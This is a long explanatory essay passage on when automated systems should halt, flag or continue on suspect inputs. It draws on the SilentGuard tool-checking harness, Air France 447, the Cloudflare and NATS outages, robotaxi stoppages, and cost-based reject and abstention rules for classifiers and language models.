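### When to withhold and when to warn

Many tools don't return counts the harness can check with an identity. For those tools, SilentGuard uses patterns learned from earlier results, such as a price always being positive or one date always coming before another. A good result can break such a pattern simply because no earlier result was like it.

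SilentGuard therefore responds according to how likely a false alarm is. If a pattern has held in all n good results seen so far, it estimates the chance of a false alarm as

1/(n + 2)

When a result fails a check, the harness repeats the call once, in case the fault was temporary. If the new result also fails, the harness withholds it if any failed check has an estimated false-alarm rate of 1% or less, and otherwise shows it with a warning. A pattern that has held in 18 good results has an estimated rate of 1/20, or 5%, so the harness only warns when a result breaks it. The pattern would have to hold in at least 98 good results before the harness could withhold a result for breaking it. An exact identity has an estimated rate of zero, so the harness withholds any result that violates one.

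This rule makes sense because withholding a good result deprives the user of an answer, while an agent can ignore a mistaken warning. But there is little evidence that warning is better for learned patterns. On ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark of failing tools, no pattern had been seen often enough to justify withholding. When Dip and colleagues withheld results there anyway, agents completed 32.1% of tasks, compared with 33.5% when they received warnings, a difference too small to settle the question.

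### The limits of withholding

The count check prevents wrong answers mostly by preventing answers. With SilentGuard, 95.8% of the runs with a fault ended in "cannot be determined", and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. (An agent can be right despite a fault. For example, an API that never reports more than 5 is still correct when the true count is 3.)

If a quarter of tasks had a fault, SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of its answers would be wrong. An unguarded agent would answer 90%, with 24.6% of its answers wrong.

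Dip and colleagues built a version of the harness that tried to find the right count itself by recounting another way. It recovered many true counts for the faults it was designed for, but on 216 tasks with new kinds of fault it returned 102 wrong counts, compared with 53 for SilentGuard. It had marked 49 of its wrong counts as verified, which would have given a user more reason to trust them than ordinary wrong answers.

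SilentGuard's 53 errors came from faults that didn't break the identity. Suppose a user asks for the number of tumours in "batch_1", and the API counts those in every batch whose name starts with "batch_1", including "batch_10". If batch_1 has 20 tumours and batch_10 has 15, the API returns 35. It returns 85 for the tumours outside batch_1, and the wrong count passes because 35 + 85 equals the total of 120. No set of queries can reveal the fault if all the API's wrong answers are consistent with one another.

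SilentGuard helped agents recover in a test with nine real APIs, where the documentation for each API gave one wrong filter name. The open models' share of correct answers rose from 3.5% without a guard to 69.5% with SilentGuard, and their share of wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%.

The gain came from a simpler check, which compares each request with the API's published list of parameters and rejects unknown names before sending it. Used alone, this check left 21.0% of answers wrong. The rejection includes the list of allowed names, so on five of the APIs the agent could usually find the right one, and at most 6% of answers were wrong. On the other four, the filter belongs inside a longer search string that the list didn't show how to write, and between 29% and 57% of answers were wrong. The check stops a bad request while it is still easy to correct, as rejecting the zero when somebody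 typed it would have done on the USS Yorktown.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to Scientific American, Kahan considers the crash the most striking example of software that aborts when it meets an unforeseen condition. In his account, the airspeed sensors froze and gave inconsistent readings, and the autopilot aborted and handed control to the pilots with no explanation of what was happening.

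The official account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The flight control computers also switch to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. |
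| 11 seconds | The copilot who isn't flying says, "we've lost the speeds". The other copilot is raising the nose, and the plane climbs. |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning starts to sound continuously. The copilot at the controls applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
| About 1 minute | All three displayed airspeeds are correct again. |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain has just returned. The stall warning stops, although the plane is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
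| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The plane hits the sea. |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

BEA's findings support an important part of Kahan's reading. The computers detected the inconsistent speeds, but the cockpit displays listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the crew fear that they were flying too fast. BEA listed the lack of a clear message among the factors behind the accident and recommended that regulators study a dedicated warning.

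However, the crew noticed the loss of airspeed within 11 seconds even without such a message. They did not connect the loss with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which tells pilots what pitch and thrust to set. Neither copilot had practised this procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. BEA's simulation indicates that the plane's pitch and altitude would have changed little if nobody had touched the controls during the first minute or so.

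Similar handovers usually ended safely. BEA studied 13 other cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every plane stayed within its safe limits, although BEA found no sign that any crew had followed the procedure. These cases make it hard to blame the accident on the handover alone, but they don't prove that the handover was safe, because the episodes were fairly short and BEA could study only those with good enough records.

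It is also far from clear that the autopilot should have stayed on. The BEA warns that two blocked sensors can give the same wrong speed, and an autopilot using that speed could move the controls in ways that don't suit the plane's real speed.

Kahan's more general proposal fits the accident better than his criticism of the autopilot does. According to Scientific American, he proposes that a failing part of a program should report what went wrong to the part that takes over, and that programming languages should require the part taking over to contain instructions for handling the report. On Air France 447, the crew took over from the autopilot. They received a poor report and had never practised responding to one in those conditions.

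The *flight director*, which shows bars on the pilots' displays to indicate how to steer, disappeared and came back several times as the speed readings changed, without any action by the crew. When the continuous stall warning began, the bars indicated that the pilots should raise the nose slightly, when they needed to lower it. BEA thinks the copilot may have followed the bars, and recommended a review of whether pilots should have to switch them back on themselves.

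### Why a stall warning may have had no effect

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. Nobody can know whether they failed to notice it or didn't believe it. BEA gives several possible reasons. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the preceding 46 seconds. The copilots were also busy. People under a heavy workload tend to trust what they see over what they hear, and this warning had no clear visual counterpart.

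The warning had also sounded twice, very briefly, just after the autopilot disconnected, which may have made it seem unreliable. Crews in similar incidents had often doubted it. It sounded in nine of the 13 other cases, usually because turbulence briefly pushed the wings' angle to the airflow past the warning threshold. Those warnings were technically correct, but most needed no drastic response. Because stalls are very rare, a warning that turbulence can set off will mostly sound when there is no stall. Most alarms from a detector of rare inputs are false for the same reason.

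BEA concludes that false warnings probably damage the credibility of real ones. It cites studies, including Parasuraman and Riley (1997), which found that people may ignore alarms that are unreliable, rare or aggressive. This is difficult for designers because suppressing false alarms makes an alarm more reliable but also rarer. BEA's own evidence comes from crews' accounts and flight recordings, not from an experiment that varied the number of false alarms, so it cannot show how many are too many.

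The warning then failed in a way that resembles a lost NaN. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the software marked the angle measurements as invalid, which stopped the warning. The crew therefore heard no warning either in normal flight or in a stall so deep that the software rejected the measurements.

Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could make the measurements valid again and restart the warning. On at least two occasions the copilot then raised the nose, and the warning stopped. A separate signal for "no valid data" would have avoided this ambiguity. BEA recommended reviewing how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

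### How people respond when an AI system expresses doubt

People who use AI are more likely to see a confidence score or a note that an answer may be wrong than to hear an alarm as insistent as an aircraft's stall warning. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI system's answers, but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

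Suppose an AI system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and people accept 90% of each. They accept 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If hedging lowers both rates to 70%, they accept 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. Either way, a fifth of the answers they accept are wrong. For a warning to lower that share, it has to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and people have to respond to it.

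Even an accurate confidence score may not help if people have no better alternative. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reviews an experiment in which users struggled with the same cases where the AI had low confidence, so rejecting its answer often meant replacing one poor guess with another. SilentGuard's agents, by contrast, could report the count as unknown.

The form of the warning also matters. A large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that showed people a language model's uncertainty in individual tokens, in relations within the answer, or in the answer as a whole.

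Marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often overall. The paper concludes that such detailed cues can make people accept more answers without getting better at spotting errors. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer made people less sure of their own final answers.

Marking relations had the same effect on confidence. It also led people to click fewer links, search the web less and say they relied more on the AI, although they didn't agree with it more often. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* suggests that people may use this kind of display as a substitute for checking elsewhere.

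## What halting costs

When SilentGuard withheld a suspicious count, the user lost one answer. In a larger system, other programs and people may depend on the part that halts, so stopping it can do more harm than the original error.

An outage at the internet company Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 allows a comparison between halting and continuing, because the same faulty file reached two versions of one program. The newer version halted, and the older one continued with a substitute number.

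### One faulty file and two defaults

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. Every request for a page goes through a program called a *proxy*, which applies the website's security settings before passing the request on. The proxy includes a bot detector, a machine-learning model that scores how likely it is that a request comes from a person rather than an automated program. Websites can block requests with low scores.

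The model uses particular traits of each request, called features, and the proxy reads the list of these features from a file. Attackers change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

In its account of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) traces the fault to a change in database permissions. The query that collected the features didn't specify which database to search. After the change it could see a second database as well, so it listed features more than once. The detector normally used about 60 features, and the proxy reserved memory for at most 200. The new file had more than 200. (Cloudflare also writes that the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so its account doesn't fully explain the number.)

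| | Newer proxy | Older proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the file | Halted with an error | Continued, and gave all traffic a bot score of zero |
| What visitors received | An error page | The normal page, unless the website blocked likely bots |
| Websites affected | Those whose traffic depended on the bot detector | Those that used bot scores to block visitors |

Cloudflare wrote the newer proxy in Rust. The code that loaded the features returned an error because there were too many. The code that called it used `unwrap`, which returns the result if there is one and panics otherwise. The check on the number of features worked, but the program's only response to the error was to stop.

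The older proxy gave every visitor a substitute score of zero, much as zero had replaced negative sensor readings. Because a zero indicated a bot, websites that blocked bots turned real people away. A high score would have let those people in, along with any bots. The choice of substitute for a failed security check therefore determines whether the system wrongly blocks legitimate users or wrongly admits the visitors it was meant to stop.

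### Two hours to find the cause

The newer proxy's failure was loud. An automated test detected it within three minutes of the first errors, but engineers needed about two hours to find the cause.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions. |
| 11:28 | The first errors reach visitors to customers' websites. |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem. |
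| 11:32 | Engineers start to investigate Workers KV, a storage service that showed the first symptoms. |
| 13:05 | They switch Workers KV and Access, a login service, to an older version of the proxy. |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the feature file is to blame and work on restoring an earlier one. |
| 14:24 | They stop the system from producing new files. |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers. |
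| 17:06 | All services work normally again. |

At first the engineers thought somebody was attacking the network, because it kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare was changing its database machines gradually, so the query sometimes ran on a machine with the new permissions and sometimes on one without them. Every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on other companies' equipment, also went down. This turned out to be a coincidence, but some engineers took it as a sign that an attacker was targeting both.

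The argument for trapping depends on a halt making the cause easier to find. Here the program did stop where it read the bad file, but the error message Cloudflare published shows only that the program called `unwrap` on an error, with nothing about the file or the limit of 200. A message such as "feature file has too many entries" might have saved much of the two hours.

The halt also spread to services that had nothing to do with bots, such as Workers KV and Access, because they relied on the proxy. Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human, relied on it too, and Cloudflare used Turnstile on its own dashboard's login page. Most customers therefore couldn't log in to change their settings while their websites were down. The debugging tools also slowed the network, because they used so much processing power to add details to each error.

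Cloudflare reduced the damage at 13:05, before anyone had found the cause, by switching Workers KV and Access to the older proxy. The older proxy had the same problem with the file, but Cloudflare reports that the effect was smaller, presumably because these services could work with wrong bot scores but not with errors.

### Whether continuing was better

For those two services, continuing clearly did less harm than halting. Comparing the two defaults across all of Cloudflare's customers is harder. Cloudflare was moving customers to the newer proxy and did not assign them at random, so the two groups may have differed in size, traffic and how many blocked bots. Cloudflare also published a chart of error pages but no count of the real people whom websites turned away, which would be hard to produce because a person blocked by mistake looks like a successfully blocked bot in the records.

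The two groups also shared one team of engineers, who were already investigating the newer proxy's errors. If every customer had been on the older proxy, the wrong scores might have lasted longer.

The older proxy is not generally safer, either. On 5 December 2025, another change to Cloudflare's settings caused errors for 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. TechInformed reports that this time the bug was in the older proxy and affected only customers who still used it with a particular set of security rules.

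Whether a system should halt or continue by default also depends on its job. During the November outage, people who tried to log in through Cloudflare Access got an error page, and none reached the application they were trying to use. This was inconvenient, but a login service that lets everybody in when it fails would be much worse. Cloudflare's email filter, by contrast, lost one of its sources of information about senders and kept running. It detected spam less accurately, but without serious consequences for customers.

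A security check *fails closed* if it blocks everything when it breaks, and *fails open* if it lets everything through. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between security and reliability. A bot detector that fails open keeps websites running but gives attackers a reason to break it.

### One flight plan stops two computers

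Engineers often guard against a halt by running a second copy of the system. On 28 August 2023, one of the busiest days of the year for British airports, a single flight plan stopped both copies of a computer system at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company. The system reads airlines' flight plans, works out which part of each route lies in UK airspace and sends that part to the controllers' computers.

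The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an independent panel, describes what happened to the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris:

1. A European system converted the plan to a standard format and added extra waypoints, which are named points along the route.
2. The NATS system found where the flight would enter UK airspace and looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
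3. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL was in the original plan, so the system accepted it.
4. In the original plan, however, DVL stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it.
5. The system treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, so that controllers would not receive corrupt data.
6. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too.

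All this took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software, as the two units on Ariane 5 did.

Suppose a hardware fault stops a computer on 1 day in 1,000, and an input that its software can't handle stops it equally often. With a second computer running the same software as a backup, hardware faults stop both on only 1 day in a million, if the faults are independent. But the bad input still stops both on 1 day in 1,000, so the backup only halves the number of outages.

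Restarting the system didn't help, because each plan stayed in a queue until the system had finished processing it. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and stopped again. They contacted the software's supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, more than four hours after the failure, and the supplier estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed after almost six hours.

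In the meantime, staff typed in flight plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 an hour on a busy day. NATS limited the number of flights, and more than 700,000 passengers had their flights delayed or cancelled. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

Halting did achieve its purpose, since nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. The panel objected to stopping every other flight plan, not to keeping a nonsensical route away from controllers.

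### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had planned for this. Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait until someone answers.

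This worked for the first few hours. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at about 5 pm requests began to arrive faster than usual and the answers took longer. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) states that some cars stayed stopped at intersections and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

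A small overload can produce long waits. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, though this doesn't show how many were on duty that evening.

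Referring an unusual intersection to a person is sensible as long as few cars meet one at the same time. During the power cut, hundreds of cars met the same problem within a few hours. Some of the waiting robotaxis also blocked others, Stanford CIS noted, so clearing a street could mean moving them in a particular order.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that the count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic jams and other drivers' behaviour, not just those involving dark traffic lights.

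The harm depends on where a car stops as well as how often. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists three cases from fire department records:

- Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.
- A stopped car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car blocked a street that a fire crew was using to reach another fire.

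Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA thinks its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to report them. It also acknowledges that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut. A fuller comparison would need the location and length of each stop. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says Waymo declined to tell a public hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

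### Stopping on a fast road

Waymo's cars caused problems mostly because they failed to start again. Stopping a fast-moving car can itself be dangerous.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than a hundred Baidu robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some on overpasses and elevated roads. Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, and that there were some minor collisions but no injuries.

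One passenger told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that his car had stopped in the middle of a ring road while large trucks sped past on both sides. He said his emergency calls from the car didn't get through. Passengers could open the doors, but according to GDN Online some hesitated to get out into heavy traffic.

A program that averages sensor readings can stop at any time without creating a traffic hazard. Stopping a self-driving car on a ring road is itself a driving manoeuvre, and the car needs a safe place to do it. If a fault affects the whole fleet, many cars have to find a safe place at once.

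### Going back to the last good input

*Code Orange* (2025), the plan Cloudflare published after its two outages, identifies two points where a better default would probably have protected its customers in November. The code that read the feature file could have used safe values instead of panicking, and the rest of the proxy could have let traffic through when the bot detector failed. Cloudflare expected that, at worst, the detector would have lost its most recent adjustments.

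In spring 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished these changes. A program that receives unusable settings now keeps its last good ones where possible, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it has none, it fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than no service. The bot detector fails open.

Cloudflare sends most new settings to a small part of its network first, and the system reverses the change if it detects a problem. For some services, the company runs separate copies for different groups of customers and updates the copy for non-paying customers first. It no longer lets its programmers use `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, and AI code reviewers flag violations.

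Keeping the last good input works only if the program can recognise a bad one. The bad file came to light in November because it exceeded the limit of 200 features, but a file with 60 features and 60 duplicates would have passed. Trying new settings on a small group can catch such a file if engineers monitor the scores as well as the error rate. The older proxy produced no errors in November, so its error rate would have looked normal, while the share of visitors with a score of zero would have jumped.

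The old input also has to remain useful. A list of bot features is probably almost as good after a few hours, but flight data goes out of date quickly as planes change speed, height and route. The controllers' computers at NATS held four hours of data when the processing system stopped. NATS told the panel that a larger store would not have helped much, because after about two hours there would be more changes than staff could type in.

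Finally, somebody has to know when the input is old. After the December outage, Cloudflare promised that a program that rejects a corrupt file would also log the error. Without that log, a detector could use the same old file for months while everybody assumed it was up to date.

### Rejecting one item

NATS could have avoided most of the disruption if its system had set the one flight plan aside for a person to check and continued with the rest. Staff already corrected a small number of rejected plans by hand, and the system normally delivered data four hours before controllers needed it, so staff would probably have had enough time to check this one.

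NATS and its supplier gave the panel three reasons for halting instead:

- The error stopped the software before it could finish the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue, so it could not pass the plan to a person.
- The software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many.
- Later messages about a flight change the details in earlier ones, so losing a message could corrupt what followed.

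The panel still thought that the system should have isolated the plan. The first reason became weaker in June 2024, when NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it would have sent this plan to a person and carried on. NATS had not known that this version contained a check for nonsensical results. The supplier left the check out when it rewrote much of the software in 2021.

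The second reason is more serious, because a system that keeps rejecting items can hide a general fault. A limit on rejections would remove much of that risk. For example, the system could set aside each plan it rejects, raise an alarm, and halt only after rejecting ten within an hour. The right limit would depend on how many plans it normally rejects and how many the staff can handle.

For the third reason, the system must also hold back later messages about the same flight, and somebody must be responsible for the rejected plan. A flight plan that disappears from the queue without reaching a person could be more dangerous than a halt, because the plane may still arrive.

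### A simpler backup

Another remedy is to let a simpler system take over. In some control systems, a complex program normally does the work while a separate monitor checks that the equipment stays within safe limits. If the equipment gets too close to a limit, a much simpler controller takes over. This controller may be slow or inefficient, but engineers can test it more thoroughly because it does less. The monitor has to act early enough for the simple controller to bring the equipment back to safety.

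A backup also must not fail on the same inputs as the main system. NATS's staff were unlikely to do so, since a person typing in a flight plan would probably not confuse a waypoint in North Dakota with one in France, but they could not process enough plans. NATS estimated that about 200 more people, at £10.75 million a year, could handle 80% of the automatic system's work during the busiest seven months. The August failure cost as much as employing such a team for seven to nine years, though most of that cost fell on airlines and passengers rather than NATS. The panel accepted that a team of this size wasn't justified, partly because more manual typing would also cause more errors.

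NATS could instead run two differently written programs. It does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but considers it too expensive for flight plans. In November 2025, Cloudflare had two programs only because it hadn't finished replacing one with the other. They helped because they responded differently to the same file, and in December the newer program kept working.

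A dependency shared by the main system and its backup is easy to overlook. Cloudflare's engineers lost time during its outages because the company's own security systems locked them out of the tools they needed. Waymo's remote assistants need a working connection to the cars, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Cloudflare has since created alternative ways to log in to 18 important services and practised using them with more than 200 staff. Practice matters when people are the backup, as it did for the pilots of Air France 447.

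A sudden rise in requests from Waymo's cars about dark traffic lights now triggers an alert. Waymo can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. The cars will therefore continue in more cases where they used to wait, which is safe only if they judge dark intersections well without a person's help.

### Where a car should stop

Designers of automated vehicles plan for a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. A parking space is usually a better place to stop than the side of a main road, which is better than a traffic lane. But a car that has lost most of its sensors may have to stop in its lane, because changing lanes without them would be more dangerous.

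After something fails, the car needs enough working sensors, steering, brakes and computing power to drive to a good stopping place. If one fault can disable all of these, the car can do little except brake. Passengers also need a way to get help, which the man on the Wuhan ring road said he didn't have.

A stopped car can cause harm even when it is unlikely to be in a crash. The car that delayed the ambulance in San Francisco didn't hit anybody. The city wants companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, and to test those plans with the emergency services. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park during the power cut, but most reports of stopped cars reached the city between 6 and 8 pm, after the company had suspended service.

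A parking place that works for one car may not work for thirty. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). The president of the local firefighters' union said the cars sometimes travel in a long line, so when the first one can't handle a situation, the others stop behind it and block the road.

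## How to choose between halting, flagging and continuing

A stopped robotaxi can hold up an ambulance, and a wrong bot score can keep real people off a website. Neither halting nor continuing is free, so the choice depends on which is likely to cost more. A simple rule compares them, using five numbers:

- p, the chance that the output will be wrong if the system continues
- L, the loss if nobody notices the error
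- d, the chance that somebody catches the error before it does harm
- r, the cost of an error that somebody catches
- H, the cost of halting

If the system continues and the output is wrong, the error costs r with probability d and L otherwise. The system should therefore halt when

p[(1 − d)L + dr] > H

Suppose L is 100, and r and H are both 5. If nobody would catch an error later, the expected loss from continuing is 100p, so the system should halt when p is above 0.05. If somebody would catch 80% of errors, the average loss per error is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24. The threshold then rises to 5/24, or about 0.21, so the system can continue with outputs that are about four times as likely to be wrong.

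If halting does more harm than an average error, the system should never halt, because p can't exceed 1. But H has to include the harm to everything that depends on the system, such as the login service that went down with Cloudflare's proxy.

### What a flag is worth

A system that flags a problem continues and asks somebody to check the output. Let a be the chance that somebody acts on the flag and c the cost of a check, and assume that a check always finds the error. Compared with continuing silently, the flag then saves on average

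a[p(1 − d)(L − r) − c]

A check replaces a loss of L with a cost of r, but only if there is an error that nobody would have caught anyway. Take the same costs as before, with p = 0.1, d = 0 and c = 1:

| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Continue silently | 10 |
| Flag, with a 10% chance that somebody acts | 9.15 |
| Flag, with a 50% chance | 5.75 |
| Flag, with a 90% chance | 2.35 |
| Halt | 5 |

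In this example, flagging is better than halting only if the chance that somebody acts on the flag is above about 59%. That chance can be far lower. In the main SilentGuard experiment, a warning alone prevented only about one wrong answer in twenty. Flagging more inputs can also lower the chance, and so make every flag less valuable, because people who get many false alarms tend to stop responding.

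### Chow's reject option

The cost rule extends a result from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) about classifiers that can reject an input, meaning that they decline to classify it. *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) explains that the best policy is to reject an input when its most probable class has a probability below 1 − t, where t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error.

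With the costs above, t is 5/100, so the classifier should answer only when its error probability is at most 5%. This is the cost rule with d = 0. An input at the threshold has error probability t, so accepting it costs tL on average and rejecting it costs H. These are equal when t = H/L.

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs. It has a 1% chance of being wrong on each of 800 inputs, 10% on each of another 150 and 40% on each of the remaining 50.

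| Policy | Inputs rejected | Expected errors | Total cost if nobody catches errors | Total cost if somebody catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reject | 0 | 43 | 4,300 | 1,032 |
| Reject if p is above 0.21 | 50 | 23 | 2,550 | **802** |
| Reject if p is above 0.05 | 200 | 8 | **1,800** | 1,192 |
| Always reject | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The best policy changes with d even when the classifier and its inputs stay the same. A team that adds a good check downstream should therefore let the classifier answer more often.

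The rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where the classifier only has to determine whether the probability of a class is above 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for language models follow the same logic. In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) shows that scoring with a target of t is equivalent to Chow's problem with a penalty of 1 − t for abstaining. Jiang also studies systems that have to learn from examples both what to answer and when to abstain. For questions with two possible answers, the option to abstain doesn't improve such a system's best guaranteed score when the target is 50% or lower. At a target of 90%, it can reduce the shortfall from a perfect score by at most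 a factor of five, and often by much less.

How much abstaining helps depends on what the system is learning. Suppose it learns from examples which pressures are unsafe for a pipe. If every pressure above some cutoff is unsafe, the only doubtful range is between the highest pressure known to be safe and the lowest known to be unsafe, and abstaining there does little harm. But if the unsafe pressures form a band that could be anywhere, a narrow band could lie between any two safe examples, so the system would have to abstain in all those gaps to avoid errors. Jiang proves that in this second case, with enough examples, abstaining helps only by a constant factor, however severe the penalty for errors.

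### When nobody knows p

The main objection to the cost rule is that nobody has measured p for unforeseen inputs, where it matters most. Chow's rule doesn't solve this problem. According to Dalitz, Chow assumed that all the classes and their probabilities were known, so an input would be rejected only if it was ambiguous, like a photograph that could show either a cat or a dog. A photograph of a bicycle calls for another kind of rejection, based on its distance from the training examples. Adding a class called "unknown" wouldn't help, because the training data can't show what unknown things look like.

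*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that even the probabilities of known classes are difficult to estimate with deep neural networks. A network's confidence can also be close to 100% on inputs far from its training data.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether language models could apply the rule themselves. Moon gave 12 versions of small open models factual questions and told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The threshold still had little effect when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right.

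Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. Ordinary code prompted the model to say whether its answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and gave the answer only if the probability was high enough. When the known answers came from the same set of questions, this worked well at a threshold of 0.5: the system answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. But when Moon set up the conversion on one dataset of trivia questions and used it on another, at a threshold of 0.75, the system scored worse than if it had always abstained. With the datasets swapped, the conversion was too cautious, but the system did not score worse than always abstaining.

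An estimate of p that works on one kind of question can be badly wrong on another, even when both kinds are short factual questions. Moon's models were small, and larger ones may do better. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by always abstaining.

An engineer who is unsure about p can still apply the rule by using p's average value. If p is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.4, the average is 0.21. But the average depends on how likely each value is, and for an unforeseen input those likelihoods are also guesses.

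### Treating unfamiliarity as a reason for caution

One reply is to halt more readily when an input is unfamiliar, but how much more readily depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a halt. In Guérin's test with brightened photographs, the network was wrong on 6.3% of ordinary images, and on 19.6%, 44.8% and 62.1% at three increasing levels of brightness. With the threshold of 0.21, it should continue on the ordinary and slightly brightened images and halt on the others. With the threshold of 0.05, it should halt on all of them, including the ordinary images. Guérin and colleagues could measure these error rates because they chose the brightening and had the right answers, but nobody can measure the error rate in advance for a change they haven't thought of.

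*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is cautious without a list of things to avoid. The agent has many models of the world and updates its belief in each as it gains experience. It selects models from the most probable down until they cover a set share of its belief, such as 95%, then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

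Suppose it has three models and must choose between a familiar action and a new one. The last two columns show the value of each action if that model is right:

| Model | Belief | Familiar action | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 26% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 4% | 0.6 | 0 |

The new action has the higher average value, 0.68, so an ordinary agent would choose it. An agent that is 95% pessimistic considers A and B, finds that the new action could be worth as little as 0.2, and chooses the familiar one. An agent that is 50% pessimistic considers only A and chooses the new action. Neither considers C, so both would ignore a disaster that only C predicted.

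An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person. It does so more often when it thinks the mentor might achieve much better results. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even one its designers never thought of, although the mentor may still cause such an event.

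The proofs require the true model of the world to be among those the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter can meet this requirement by including an enormous range of computable models, but no real computer could then do the calculations. They hope that practical approximations will keep the same properties. They also cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Asking for help

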